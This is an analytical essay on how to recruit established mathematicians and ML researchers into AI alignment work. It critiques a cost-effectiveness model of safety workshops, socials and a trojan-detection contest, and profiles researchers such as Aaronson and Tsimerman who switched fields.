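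Colbourn spent a year discussing the fellowship idea with people in the field and privately contacted organisations that could have run it, but none wanted to. By the time he published the proposal, he thought a global halt to developing the most advanced AI was more urgent.

Less extreme offers may have a longer record. A participant in another online discussion said that people had offered a few leading researchers more than $500,000 a year, though not systematically, and that academics in ML and computer science often refused because they were used to such offers from industry. This account is second-hand but plausible. Professors who wanted to maximise their income would probably have left for a company already, so those who remain are the least likely to accept.

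The proposal also has a risk that ordinary grants mostly avoid. Colbourn worried that people attracted by money might learn about advanced AI and then decide to build it, which he said could be a decisive objection. He suggested asking for a rough research plan before committing to the full year, which would help identify people with no interest in alignment but could not prevent someone from changing their mind later.

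The Alignment Project has since tested a cheaper version of the idea. Bergemann and Morris, two very distinguished economists, joined a project whose funding was normally capped at £1 million and shared with colleagues. AISI had found a question about alignment in the subject they already studied, so it did not have to pay them to work on something that bored them. That fits Yudkowsky's first objection and also suggests a way around it. His second objection remains, since it will take several years to find out whether their results help anyone align an AI system.

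One of P.'s readers suggested an approach that funders could try sooner, which is to recruit younger people who have done impressive technical work but are less famous and less busy than Tao. They would cost much less than $5 million each, so a funder could support enough of them to learn whether the approach works. If Colbourn's idea still seemed promising, someone could run the two-week retreat on its own and count how many guests were working on alignment a year later.

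## What do workshops and other conference events buy for their cost?

Attending a conference event takes an evening or a couple of days, so an organiser can reach hundreds of researchers for less than the price of one grant. Most attendees probably return to their previous work. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a cost model in which its events were still much better value than paying someone to do the research. That result depends on the events causing a small, lasting change in what participants work on, and nobody measured whether they did.

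### The NeurIPS workshop and social

People who travel to NeurIPS can also attend workshops, which are meetings on one subject with their own call for papers, and socials, which are informal evening gatherings. The Center for AI Safety held an ML Safety Workshop there in 2022, covering the four problem areas that Hendrycks and colleagues had listed in 2021. As far as the organisers knew, no earlier workshop at a leading ML conference had discussed existential risk so openly.

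The workshop offered $100,000 in awards. Half was for the best papers, and half for authors who explained in an appendix how their work related to existential risk. These authors had to engage with existing arguments about the risk or with strategies for reducing it.

The award for risk analyses came close to paying for relabelling, since an author could add the appendix to a finished robustness paper without changing any experiments. The Center's modellers did not expect entrants' papers to be much more relevant than what they would have written anyway. They hoped that writing the analysis would slightly change what authors chose to study later. That is possible, because an author who has to answer published arguments may think about them for longer than someone on a 37-minute call with Arkose.

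About 107 teams submitted papers. A reader who ran the model's published code found that it assumes about 590 participants at the workshop and 310 at the social. These counts are generous because they include anyone who followed one complete workshop presentation or stayed at the social for more than five minutes.

The Center still holds socials. It organised one on the safety of AI agents with the UK AI Security Institute, listed by NeurIPS for 3 December 2025. The social had a 30-minute panel, a few questions, and then conversation over drinks and snacks.

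### FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, runs larger, invitation-only meetings. Its page *London Alignment Workshop* describes the series as being for top ML researchers and practitioners from companies, universities and governments. Several take place alongside a big conference, so professors who are already travelling need only add a day or two.

The 2025 workshop in Singapore drew over 150 researchers, according to *FAR.AI Staff*. More than 300 people attended the San Diego workshop just before NeurIPS that December, FAR.AI reported in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). The London workshop in March 2026 drew more than 200 researchers, policymakers and practitioners, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). The most recent edition listed in *Past Events* took place in Seoul on 6 July 2026.

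FAR.AI's accounts of its San Diego and London events describe the talks in detail but give no costs, no breakdown of attendees by seniority and no follow-up survey. The speaker list is a rough substitute for attendee data. FAR.AI gave a university affiliation for 12 of the 18 people who gave short talks in San Diego, but some already worked on safety, including Daniel Kang, who co-wrote CVE-Bench, and Bo Li, who was a judge for SafeBench. FAR.AI can clearly attract established academics, but it is unclear how many were new to alignment.

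Junior people also attend these workshops. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, kyungeunlim describes going to one in London as a fellow of ERA, an AI safety research fellowship. Only about 15% of the fellows who applied were invited. The organisers encouraged everyone to book one-to-one meetings through an app, and kyungeunlim had three or four a day. At that rate, a professor could question six to eight people in two days, whereas nearly everyone who spoke to Arkose had one call with one person.

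Some sessions also addressed practical barriers. In San Diego, the leading funders of alignment research held a panel, which would help a professor who needs a grant for her next student. In London, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that alignment theorists should choose topics that ML practitioners care about, make testable predictions, and consider how much computing power their proposals need. An experienced researcher could start on such proposals more easily than on much of the existing theory.

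### How to count a research year

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (July 2023) describes the Center for AI Safety's model. The model covers the workshop, the social and the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, in which teams looked for hidden behaviours in neural networks.

The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability for the ML community, at her most productive, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (defending models against inputs designed to fool them). She also has to do the work now and remain in AI. The modellers then scaled other people's work up or down from this standard:

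QARYs per participant = *E* × *A* × ∫ *L* × *R* × *P* × *D* × *S* d*t*

The integral runs over the 60 years after the event, and the letters stand for:

- *E*: the value of the person's job compared with a research scientist's
- *A*: ability, where the average ML researcher is 1
- *L*: the amount of research the person does each year
- *R*: the relevance of the topic, where adversarial robustness is 1
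- *P*: productivity compared with the person's peak
- *D*: a discount that makes research 20% less valuable for each year of delay
- *S*: the chance that the person still works in AI

The benefit of an event is the total with the event minus the total without it.

In the modellers' first, simple example, a programme spends $100,000 on 100 researchers who would otherwise do irrelevant work for 60 years. Afterwards, each has a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead, which raises average relevance from 0 to 0.01. With every other factor set to 1 and no discount, each researcher produces 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs, so the group produces 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

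One person working on adversarial robustness for the whole 60 years would also produce 60 QARYs, so the example assumes that the programme can buy an entire research career for $100,000. With the 20% discount, 60 years of steady work would be worth only about 4.5 years of work done today, and the programme would produce about 45 QARYs per $1 million.

### A very small change of topic

For the Trojan Detection Challenge, the modellers gave trojan research a relevance of 10. They believed that half of what the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered were already doing was relevant trojan research, and that the other half was on topics with a relevance of 0.1. The average was therefore:

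0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05

They then assumed that the contest permanently shifted 2% of research to trojans, and gave the new average as 5.15. The arithmetic works if the 2% applies only to the less relevant half, which makes it 1% of all the research:

0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 0.1 ≈ 5.15

Shifting 2% of all the research would have given about 5.25. In practice, a 1% shift could mean that everyone spends two or three more days a year on trojans, or that one person in a hundred switches to them completely. The modellers assumed no lasting change for engineers, who made up a large share of the entrants. For the workshop and social, they assumed a lasting rise in relevance of about the same size, between 0.05 and 0.1.

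### Why the social came out so far ahead

| Programme | Cost | Cost per participant | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Social | $5,200 | $15 | 150 | 29,000 |
| ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | $200 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | $300 | 26 | 390 |
| Pay a scientist for one year | $500,000 | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Pay a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

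The last two rows are hypothetical grants for trojan research, which the modellers added for comparison. Most of the gap between them and the events comes from the cost per participant, which for the social was about the price of a sandwich and a drink.

The other large influence on the results is the value assigned to each job. The modellers counted a professor as 10 research scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of a research scientist. Students count for more after graduating (about 0.67 on average) because some become professors. Adding these weights roughly doubled the results for the social and the workshop, but cut the contest's result by more than 60%.

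The weights also limit the share of professors the modellers could have assumed. In the reader's run of the code, the social's 310 attendees counted as 680 scientists, an average of 2.2 each. A professor counts as 10, so professors could make up at most 22% of the attendees. The same calculation gives limits of 19% for the workshop and 3% for the contest. These are upper limits on the model's inputs, and the true shares could be lower.

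The social's 150 QARYs are equivalent to one professor working on trojans for about 18 months, since a professor's year of trojan research counts as about 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs. It is believable that an evening with 310 people occasionally leads to that much work but usually doesn't.

The modellers favoured the imaginary grants in one respect, by assuming that the funded scientist and student had ten times the ability of an average ML researcher while everyone at the events had average ability. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which uses the same comparison, explains that this is like assuming a funder can reliably pick unusually productive people. One reader of that paper found that every ability setting in the code was 1 and asked where the factor of ten came from. With average ability, the funded scientist would produce only about 17 QARYs per $1 million.

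But the comparison leaves out a grant to a professor, which a funder trying to recruit established researchers would probably consider. The associate professor in the earlier example earns about $185,500 with summer pay. If she has average ability and spends one year on trojans instead of something irrelevant, she should produce about 84 QARYs, the same as the brilliant scientist, because her job counts for ten times as much. That is about 450 QARYs per $1 million, slightly more than the contest. University overheads could double the cost and bring her figure below the contest's. Even so, the contest's advantage over funding people directly depends heavily on who is funded.

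The same method also favours established researchers over students. Small stipends for undergraduates were estimated at 340 QARYs per $1 million and a student group at a top university at 140, both far below the workshop. Much of the gap comes from the 20% annual discount, which makes one year of research today worth about six years of research done eight years from now, when an undergraduate might be finishing a doctorate.

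The modellers chose 20% because ML topics often grow exponentially, so an early researcher can influence a topic far more than someone who joins hundreds of others already working on it. They thought 30% was plausible too, but acknowledged that others might prefer later research, done with more advanced ML models. Anyone with that preference would find students a better investment than the modellers estimated.

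### What if the lasting change is smaller?

The modellers estimated how much participants changed topic by asking people who had run the programmes what they thought participants worked on before and after, then adjusting the answers to make them consistent. They admitted that this was not a robust way to estimate such an important number, and that they made most of the model's assumptions after "a short moment of thought".

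If the lasting change were a tenth of what the modellers assumed, the social would produce 2,900 QARYs per $1 million, the workshop 330 and the contest about 40. These figures come from rough arithmetic, not a rerun of the model. The contest would fall well below the funded scientist's 170, while the workshop and social would stay above it. The workshop would fall below 170 only if the change were about a twentieth of the assumed size, and the social only if it were less than a hundredth.

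That seems reassuring for the social, but perhaps no attendee will do anything differently in the long run, in which case the low price per person doesn't help. Even Gates's long one-to-one interviews may not have led anyone to take up alignment research, and someone who spent six minutes at the social would count as an attendee in the model.

The relevance ratings are equally uncertain, since they are the Center's judgements about which topics matter. The modellers say that switching between two plausible opinions about relevance could change the final result more than a thousandfold. They also modelled a hypothetical contest on power aversion (stopping AI systems from seeking power) and gave the topic a relevance of 100. With $15,000 less in prize money than the Trojan Detection Challenge, they estimated that this contest would produce 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, about 25 times as many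 as the Challenge.

This assumes that a contest on power aversion would attract similar entrants and change the same share of their later research. But Oliver Zhang, who advised the modellers, had already found that topics outside mainstream research drew fewer entrants. If a power aversion contest drew a tenth as many people as a trojans contest, it would lose most of its advantage.

### Readers' objections

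One reader examined the code for the social and found that, in the model, the event raised attendees' average relevance from about 0.21 to 0.26. The reader was surprised that a single social could raise it by 25% and asked where the number came from. The modellers had divided a total gain of 20.6 by 400 attendees, and the reader took this to mean that 103 people had each gained 0.2.

The modellers may instead have expected a one in five chance that one attendee would move to a topic with a relevance of 100. That would account for 20 of the 20.6, nearly all of the social's value. This is easier to believe than 103 small changes, but it is a guess about one unlikely event. The reader also noticed that the code used an average of about 312 attendees elsewhere, not 400. If the total gain is right, correcting the mismatch would make the social look about 28% better.

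Someone else asked how the modellers had estimated how many people the workshop and social converted to more relevant research. The reply used the workshop's 107 teams as an example. People involved in the workshop believed that, without it, about 3% of papers would have been on topics with a relevance of 100, 30% on topics with a relevance of 10, 30% on topics as relevant as adversarial robustness, and most of the rest on topics with a relevance of 0.1. The reply gave the average relevance as 3.41, but these shares give about 6.3. This possible mistake matters little because the benefit depends on the change in relevance.

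They also expected the workshop to produce some extra papers:

| Relevance of topic | Papers expected | Share due to the workshop | Added relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 30% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 30% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30% | 0.15 |

The last column adds up to 9.45, which is a rise of about 0.09 for each of the 107 teams and agrees with the range the modellers give. More than half of the total comes from a one in twenty chance of a single highly relevant paper. Even if the estimate is correct, an organiser who runs the workshop for ten years has a 60% chance of never seeing such a paper.

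The questioner replied that turning the intuitions of people who run programmes into a decision might work for the Center, but outsiders still did not know why those people believed what they did. The modeller who responded agreed that the process was far from perfect and wanted to survey participants before and after future events.

The modeller also argued that the ranking of the three programmes did not depend much on these guesses. The assumed changes in relevance differed only by a factor of about two, while cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20 and the average value of participants' jobs by about seven. The questioner pointed out that the ranking would change if workshops converted 100 times as many people as socials, or the reverse. This objection is sound because the factor of two is itself a guess. People who spend weeks writing a workshop paper might well change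 more than people who attend a social.

### Why not hold 200 socials?

$1 million would pay for about 190 socials at $5,200 each. But only three leading ML conferences take place each year, and many of the same people go to all of them, so spending $1 million on socials could not produce 29,000 QARYs. The modellers acknowledge that socials scale much less well than workshops and prizes. With a large budget, they would run several kinds of programme at once.

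The social's result is also sensitive to the cost of staff time. Its budget included about $2,700 in fixed costs, such as planning. In one test, the modellers raised the hours spent by 78% and wages by a third. If the fixed costs were all wages, they would rise to about $6,400, more than the entire budget, and the social could not take place. An organiser whose staff work unpaid evenings may therefore underestimate what a social costs.

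The modellers estimated that with $75,000 less in prize money, the workshop would cost $35,000 and produce 250 QARYs instead of 360. That is about 7,000 QARYs per $1 million, whereas the extra $75,000 would add only 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million. On these figures, the extra prize money was much less cost-effective than the first $35,000, but still more cost-effective than funding a scientist.

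The modellers wanted their results to support decisions, not determine them. They warned that the model leaves out how programmes affect one another. For example, a professor might hear about alignment at a social, submit a paper to a workshop a year later and then apply to the Alignment Project. Her change of field would depend on all three, and evaluating each separately could credit the change to any of them or to none.

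### What would an organiser have to measure?

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* suggests the right comparison, which is to set participants' research records before and after the event against those of similar people who did not take part. An organiser would need to record each participant's name and job, with permission, and collect their papers from the three years before the event and the three years after. Someone who didn't know which people had attended could then check the papers for relabelling.

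Finding similar people who didn't attend is harder, because those who choose to attend are already more interested. FAR.AI could deal with this better than most organisers, since it receives more applications than it accepts. It could allocate the last 50 places by lottery among applicants it considers equally suitable, then compare those who got a place with those who didn't.

However, a study of one event would have too few participants to detect the changes in the Center's model. If 2% of researchers would have moved into alignment anyway and a workshop raised this to 3%, a study would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Singapore, San Diego and London workshops had about 650 participants in total. A follow-up of that size could show whether an event moved 10% of attendees into alignment, but it could not distinguish 1% from none.

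Organisers can still look for individual participants who changed field because of an event. Arb Research surveyed and tracked participants in AI Safety Camp, a programme that introduces newcomers to AI safety. It estimated that 5–10% of them plausibly became safety researchers because of the programme, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. The 2022 workshop would have matched that cost per researcher if between four and nine of its roughly 590 participants had changed field because of it. A few people could check this by asking participants what they work on now, what they had planned to work on before, and whom they met at the event. They could then read the papers of anyone who reports a change.

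The Center for AI Safety could start with the roughly 107 teams that submitted papers. They have had nearly four years to change topic, and most of their work published since then should be easy to find.

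## What moved the established researchers who did switch?

The researchers whose moves into alignment are best documented mostly describe a jump in what AI could do, conversations with people already in the field, and a problem that suited their skills. None of their moves seems to have begun with a contest, a benchmark or an outreach programme. Their accounts are more detailed than anything the programmes have published about their participants, but they come from a handful of people, most of them famous, who chose to explain their decision publicly. Scientists who considered the same move but decided against it had little reason to write about it.

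### Scott Aaronson's leave from quantum computing

Aaronson, the complexity theorist whom OpenAI found through his blog, had known since about 2005 about the people who worried over AI risk, but had kept his distance. He explains in *OpenAI!*, a blog post from June 2022, that he could not see what anyone could usefully do about the danger so early, even if it was enormous.

He changed his mind because of GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's models for text and images. They made it seem prudent to worry about more powerful systems, and researchers could test their ideas on them. He also admitted that he had waited until he could point to such advances to justify the subject to critics. He thought his reason for waiting was principled, because he could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the scientific mainstream, but he conceded that this might be self-serving.

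However, every computer scientist could see GPT-3 in 2022, and few changed topic. Aaronson also had an unusual personal connection to alignment through Paul Christiano, his former undergraduate student at MIT, who later founded the Alignment Research Center. Christiano worked part-time on AI safety during his doctorate in quantum computing, then left that field and helped start OpenAI's safety group. He brought ideas from complexity theory into alignment, including the debate method that UK AISI later built its agenda around. By the time readers asked Aaronson what would induce him to work on alignment, some of its questions were already framed in terms of complexity theory, his own field.

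He replied that money mattered less to him than having a technical question he might be able to answer, even a small one, and an unusual angle on it. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

He had to give up fairly little. He took one year's leave from the University of Texas at Austin, worked mostly from home, and kept 30% of his time for his quantum centre, students and postdocs. He expected to keep doing complexity theory in a new domain and then return to quantum computing. He told a reader that he hesitated most over the students who had been counting on his course.

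Aaronson had not settled on a project when he arrived, but he had three candidates. The first was a theory of how a system can learn when a single wrong query might be fatal. The second was what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output, and how hard it is to compute one. The third was whether weak agents can verify the work of strong ones. Checking a solution is often easier than finding it, and for some classic problems theorists conjecture that the gap in difficulty is exponential. The gap is usually much smaller in machine learning, and Aaronson wanted to know how far methods such as debate could widen it.

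His best-known project at OpenAI was instead a hidden statistical watermark that would let people identify text written by a language model. This is useful against misuse, such as spam, but does little to make a model pursue what its developers intend. A funder counting alignment researchers would have included him, although much of the benefit went to AI safety more broadly.

Aaronson's leave lasted longer than planned. Filan (2023) introduced him in an interview as spending a year at the company, but in January 2024 Aaronson told The Texas Orator (2024) that he was still on leave. A reader later asked whether his view of the importance of AI safety had changed during his time there. In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson was not sure that it had changed in the last two years, after one "monster" revision. If that revision was the one he described in 2022, he already believed AI safety was important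 when he took the job, and the job let him act on that belief.

Some critics suspected that OpenAI wanted Aaronson's name more than his research. He answered that he could not prove them wrong and that they would have to judge by his work.

### Jacob Tsimerman's change of plan

Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal on 23 July 2026 and announced the same day that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI. By 8 September he had announced a new institute, either in place of the OpenAI job or after it.

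Tsimerman's concern predated both plans. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sorted the ways AI could kill almost everyone into five categories, in the hope of building public support for prevention. Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety at Berkeley, became the institute's co-founder.

Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), a profile published on the morning of the award, reports that Tsimerman had already moved his research towards safety. He expected AI to be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students because he feared he would be preparing them for careers that might not exist. Not taking students also removed one of the commitments that usually slow professors who change fields.

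Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) reports on an interview he gave to New Scientist. He had waited for years to see whether AI would become as useful as some researchers claimed. Then he began using it and watched it solve problems he might have worked on himself. He still thought of himself as a mathematician and felt a kind of grief. Current safety practice seemed informal to him because developers ask a model to behave, check that it does, and more or less stop checking once it has behaved for long enough. He wanted stricter tests, in which a model could not carry out certain operations until other conditions were met, though he said this was much easier to describe than to build.

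Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, offered a more sceptical explanation in *Requiem for a Field?*. He called Tsimerman a very special case. Tsimerman had given up school competitions after a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a Fields Medal again left him with no bigger prize to chase. OpenAI can also pay far more than a university, and AI has made competitive problem-solving less attractive. A reader objected that Tsimerman had meant the problem-solving that mathematicians do in research rather than in olympiads.

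Woit's explanation and Tsimerman's own could both be true, since a sincere worry about AI is easier to act on when a researcher has little left to achieve in their current field. Quanta Magazine reports that Tsimerman reconsidered his career after each milestone. If other researchers do the same, recruiters might have more success just after someone gets tenure or a major prize than in the years before, but one medallist is weak evidence for that.

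Reports of Jacob Tsimerman's employment differ. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he was leaving the university and thought the best place to work on safety was inside a machine-learning laboratory. But *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes him as saying of Toronto, "I'm going on leave, but I'm not leaving". Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, writes that he took leave to work at OpenAI, while Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, writes that he founded the institute instead. It is unclear whether he ever started at OpenAI. His plans changed within seven weeks, which was less risky for him than it would have been for someone who had resigned.

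### An institute that recruits other mathematicians

The Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) is a nonprofit with Tsimerman as scientific director and Critch as executive director. Its premise is that nobody has a rigorous account of what a safe AI system would be, even in theory. Hemmadi reports that it will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving.

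That is probably enough for more than one group. Half an academic year costs about $102,000 at the median American salary for a full professor of computing, so salaries for 30 visitors would total roughly $3.1 million. Housing, staff and permanent researchers would add to this.

A semester gives visitors far longer with specialists than a workshop does. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes an institute's plans for seminars, guest lectures and working groups to bring newcomers up to date on existing theories. The first full semester is planned for January 2027. When speed matters, the institute will publish lecture notes or blog posts instead of waiting for peer review. Tsimerman said the institute was not interested in credit at all. Assistant professors need credit more than he does, so the institute may appeal mainly to people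 with tenure.

MAISI will also provide evidence on whether senior recruits bring others with them, though none of its visitors has arrived yet. If even ten of them kept working on alignment, recruiting them might be Tsimerman's largest contribution.

### From physics, and from machine learning itself

Mike Winer, now 30, is less senior. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, which draws on a New York Times report, says he gave up a promising physics career in 2024 to join the Alignment Research Center, which has eight employees. He went to California because he feared a catastrophe, and he works on mathematics that would let people predict what an AI system will do.

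Winer has since tried to interest other people. He covered a whiteboard with equations for visitors from Berkeley, asked whether it made sense, and got no answer. He then started over by explaining the reason for the research. One visitor, a postdoc in statistics, said that AI was solving in hours problems he had expected to work on for years. Winer replied that he had felt the same blow to his pride, but worried much more about everyone he knew dying. The visitors had the right skills and had come to the office, so this was a good opportunity for recruitment, yet a technical presentation alone left them silent. The article does not say whether any of them took up the work.

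Three well-known people moved into alignment or safety work from within machine learning, unlike Aaronson, Tsimerman and Winer, who came from outside it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, turned to safety in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and founded LawZero in 2025. Sam Bowman went from language-processing research at New York University to alignment work at Anthropic. John Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment, then left after about six months and joined Thinking Machines.

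Bengio and Bowman had established academic careers to fall back on. Schulman could choose among leading companies, and he had worked on training models from human feedback before he moved, so he was not new to alignment. His short stay at Anthropic is a reason not to count a change of employer as a lasting change of field. It does not show that he lost interest in alignment, because companies that build models also do some alignment work.

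An employer's plans can also change after a researcher joins. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the company's opposition to a Californian bill on AI safety was in some sense "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". Aaronson joined OpenAI in 2022, though he had a university post to return to.

### Comparing the triggers

| | Aaronson | Tsimerman | Winer |
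|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier field | Quantum computing | Number theory and geometry | Physics |
| Stated reason for the move | GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 made the risk credible and ideas testable | AI solved problems he might have worked on, and he thought the risks had become enormous | Fear of a catastrophe |
| Known personal contact | Blog readers, Leike and Christiano | Critch | Not reported |
| Problem close to old skills | Verifying a stronger system | Proofs about how AI systems behave | Mathematics for predicting AI behaviour |
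| Arrangement | Leave, with 30% of his time kept | Leave, then a new nonprofit | Job at a nonprofit |

The two fullest accounts both include a jump in AI capability, and Bengio also switched after one. But colleagues who didn't switch saw the same systems, so these jumps cannot explain the difference. A personal contact and a suitable problem are better candidates, but they may also be common among researchers who stayed. Without accounts from those researchers, nobody can tell how much difference the contact or the problem made.

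The contacts came from a small circle. Aaronson thanked Christiano and Geoffrey Irving for guidance in 2022, and both are now advisers to MAISI. A theorist who knows none of these people might find the same move much harder.

Money's role is harder to assess, because few people like to say they changed fields for it. Aaronson said it was not the main thing, and Woit suspected it mattered for Tsimerman. In both cases the salary came with a problem the researcher already found interesting, so these moves don't show whether money alone would persuade someone to switch.

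Informal outreach contributed in one case. The blog readers who questioned Aaronson asked what he would need, which took them a few minutes, and somebody with a job to offer happened to be reading. This is weak evidence that such outreach works, because other readers may have asked many other scientists the same question and received no useful answer.

### Mathematicians who ask what to do next

In September 2026, an academic mathematician posted *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* on LessWrong. A year earlier, colleagues had responded to arguments about extinction with incredulous stares. They still stared, but now they also asked, "So what should I do now?" The mathematician had no good answer. Most of the distress the post described was about losing work to AI systems, which were proving theorems that could have made a career. Senior researchers were leaving for frontier AI companies,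 some of them "without even having considered x-risk [existential risk] for five minutes".

This is one person's impression. When a reader asked for examples, the author said it rested almost exclusively on conversations with other mathematicians. There is independent evidence of the alarm, but not of the departures. Coda Story quotes an August essay by Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, in which she wrote that language models "pose an existential threat to the mathematical community". She published it the day after OpenAI released ten new mathematical results.

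The post's author had persuaded about 20 colleagues and acquaintances that the chance of an AI catastrophe was above 5%, but did not report that any of them had taken up alignment research. These conversations relied on existing trust and sometimes required the author to be forceful, so repeating them with near-strangers seemed difficult and less likely to work. Recruitment was only a "stretch goal". The author mainly wanted to discourage academics from joining frontier companies before they had heard the arguments about risk, and thought this would be much easier than finding them alignment work.

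In the earlier formula for changing topic, AI's success in mathematics lowers *C*, what a mathematician gives up by leaving an old speciality, because the speciality now seems to offer less. But *C* falls just as much for a mathematician who joins a company to make its models more capable. Alarm about AI's progress in mathematics therefore gives mathematicians a reason to leave their field, but not to choose alignment in particular. It probably has less effect on established ML researchers, because AI companies still want their existing skills.

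Readers disagreed about whether mathematicians would find anything useful to do. One working mathematician agreed with a comment that many problems in the theory of AI agents are either too vague or too hard. The example was counterlogicals, questions about what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. Somebody has to decide what properties a sensible answer should have before anyone can prove theorems about them. Another reader doubted that anyone could direct newcomers to the parts of alignment that matter most.

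Others were already trying to recruit mathematicians. One had written them an invitation and released more than 100 pages of open problems, generated by Claude and GPT and organised into eight research agendas, for people to work on together. Generating problems this way means it takes little effort to offer a mathematician a concrete question, but somebody still has to check that the questions are worth answering. A reader asked whether the older strategy of turning alignment into attractive mathematical puzzles had ever brought in anyone who would otherwise have ignored the subject. Nobody in the discussion named such a person, although Aaronson comes close to being one.

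### Do they go into safety or capabilities?

Nobody seems to have counted the senior mathematicians and ML researchers who have joined AI companies in 2026, let alone how many of them work on safety rather than capabilities. The LessWrong author's impression is that many give safety little thought. Tsimerman said he was going to work on safety, but his announcement attracted attention partly because it was unusual, so it is a poor guide to what others do.

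New funding will not necessarily bring people into alignment either. In October, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to the rise of AI in their field. That is 50% more than MAISI's initial grant. Someone who can stay in mathematics with better tools has less reason to leave it for alignment.

Some mathematicians who choose safety cannot find a position. A commenter who was leaving a postdoc in mathematical physics reported that Resolution, a new safety organisation, had stopped taking applications for its learning-theory team because it had received too many, and that its hiring managers were spending their time on less developed areas. Persuading more people to apply to that team would not have led to more hires. This account is second-hand and concerns one team, but it matches what hiring managers told MATS about their limited capacity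 to take people on.
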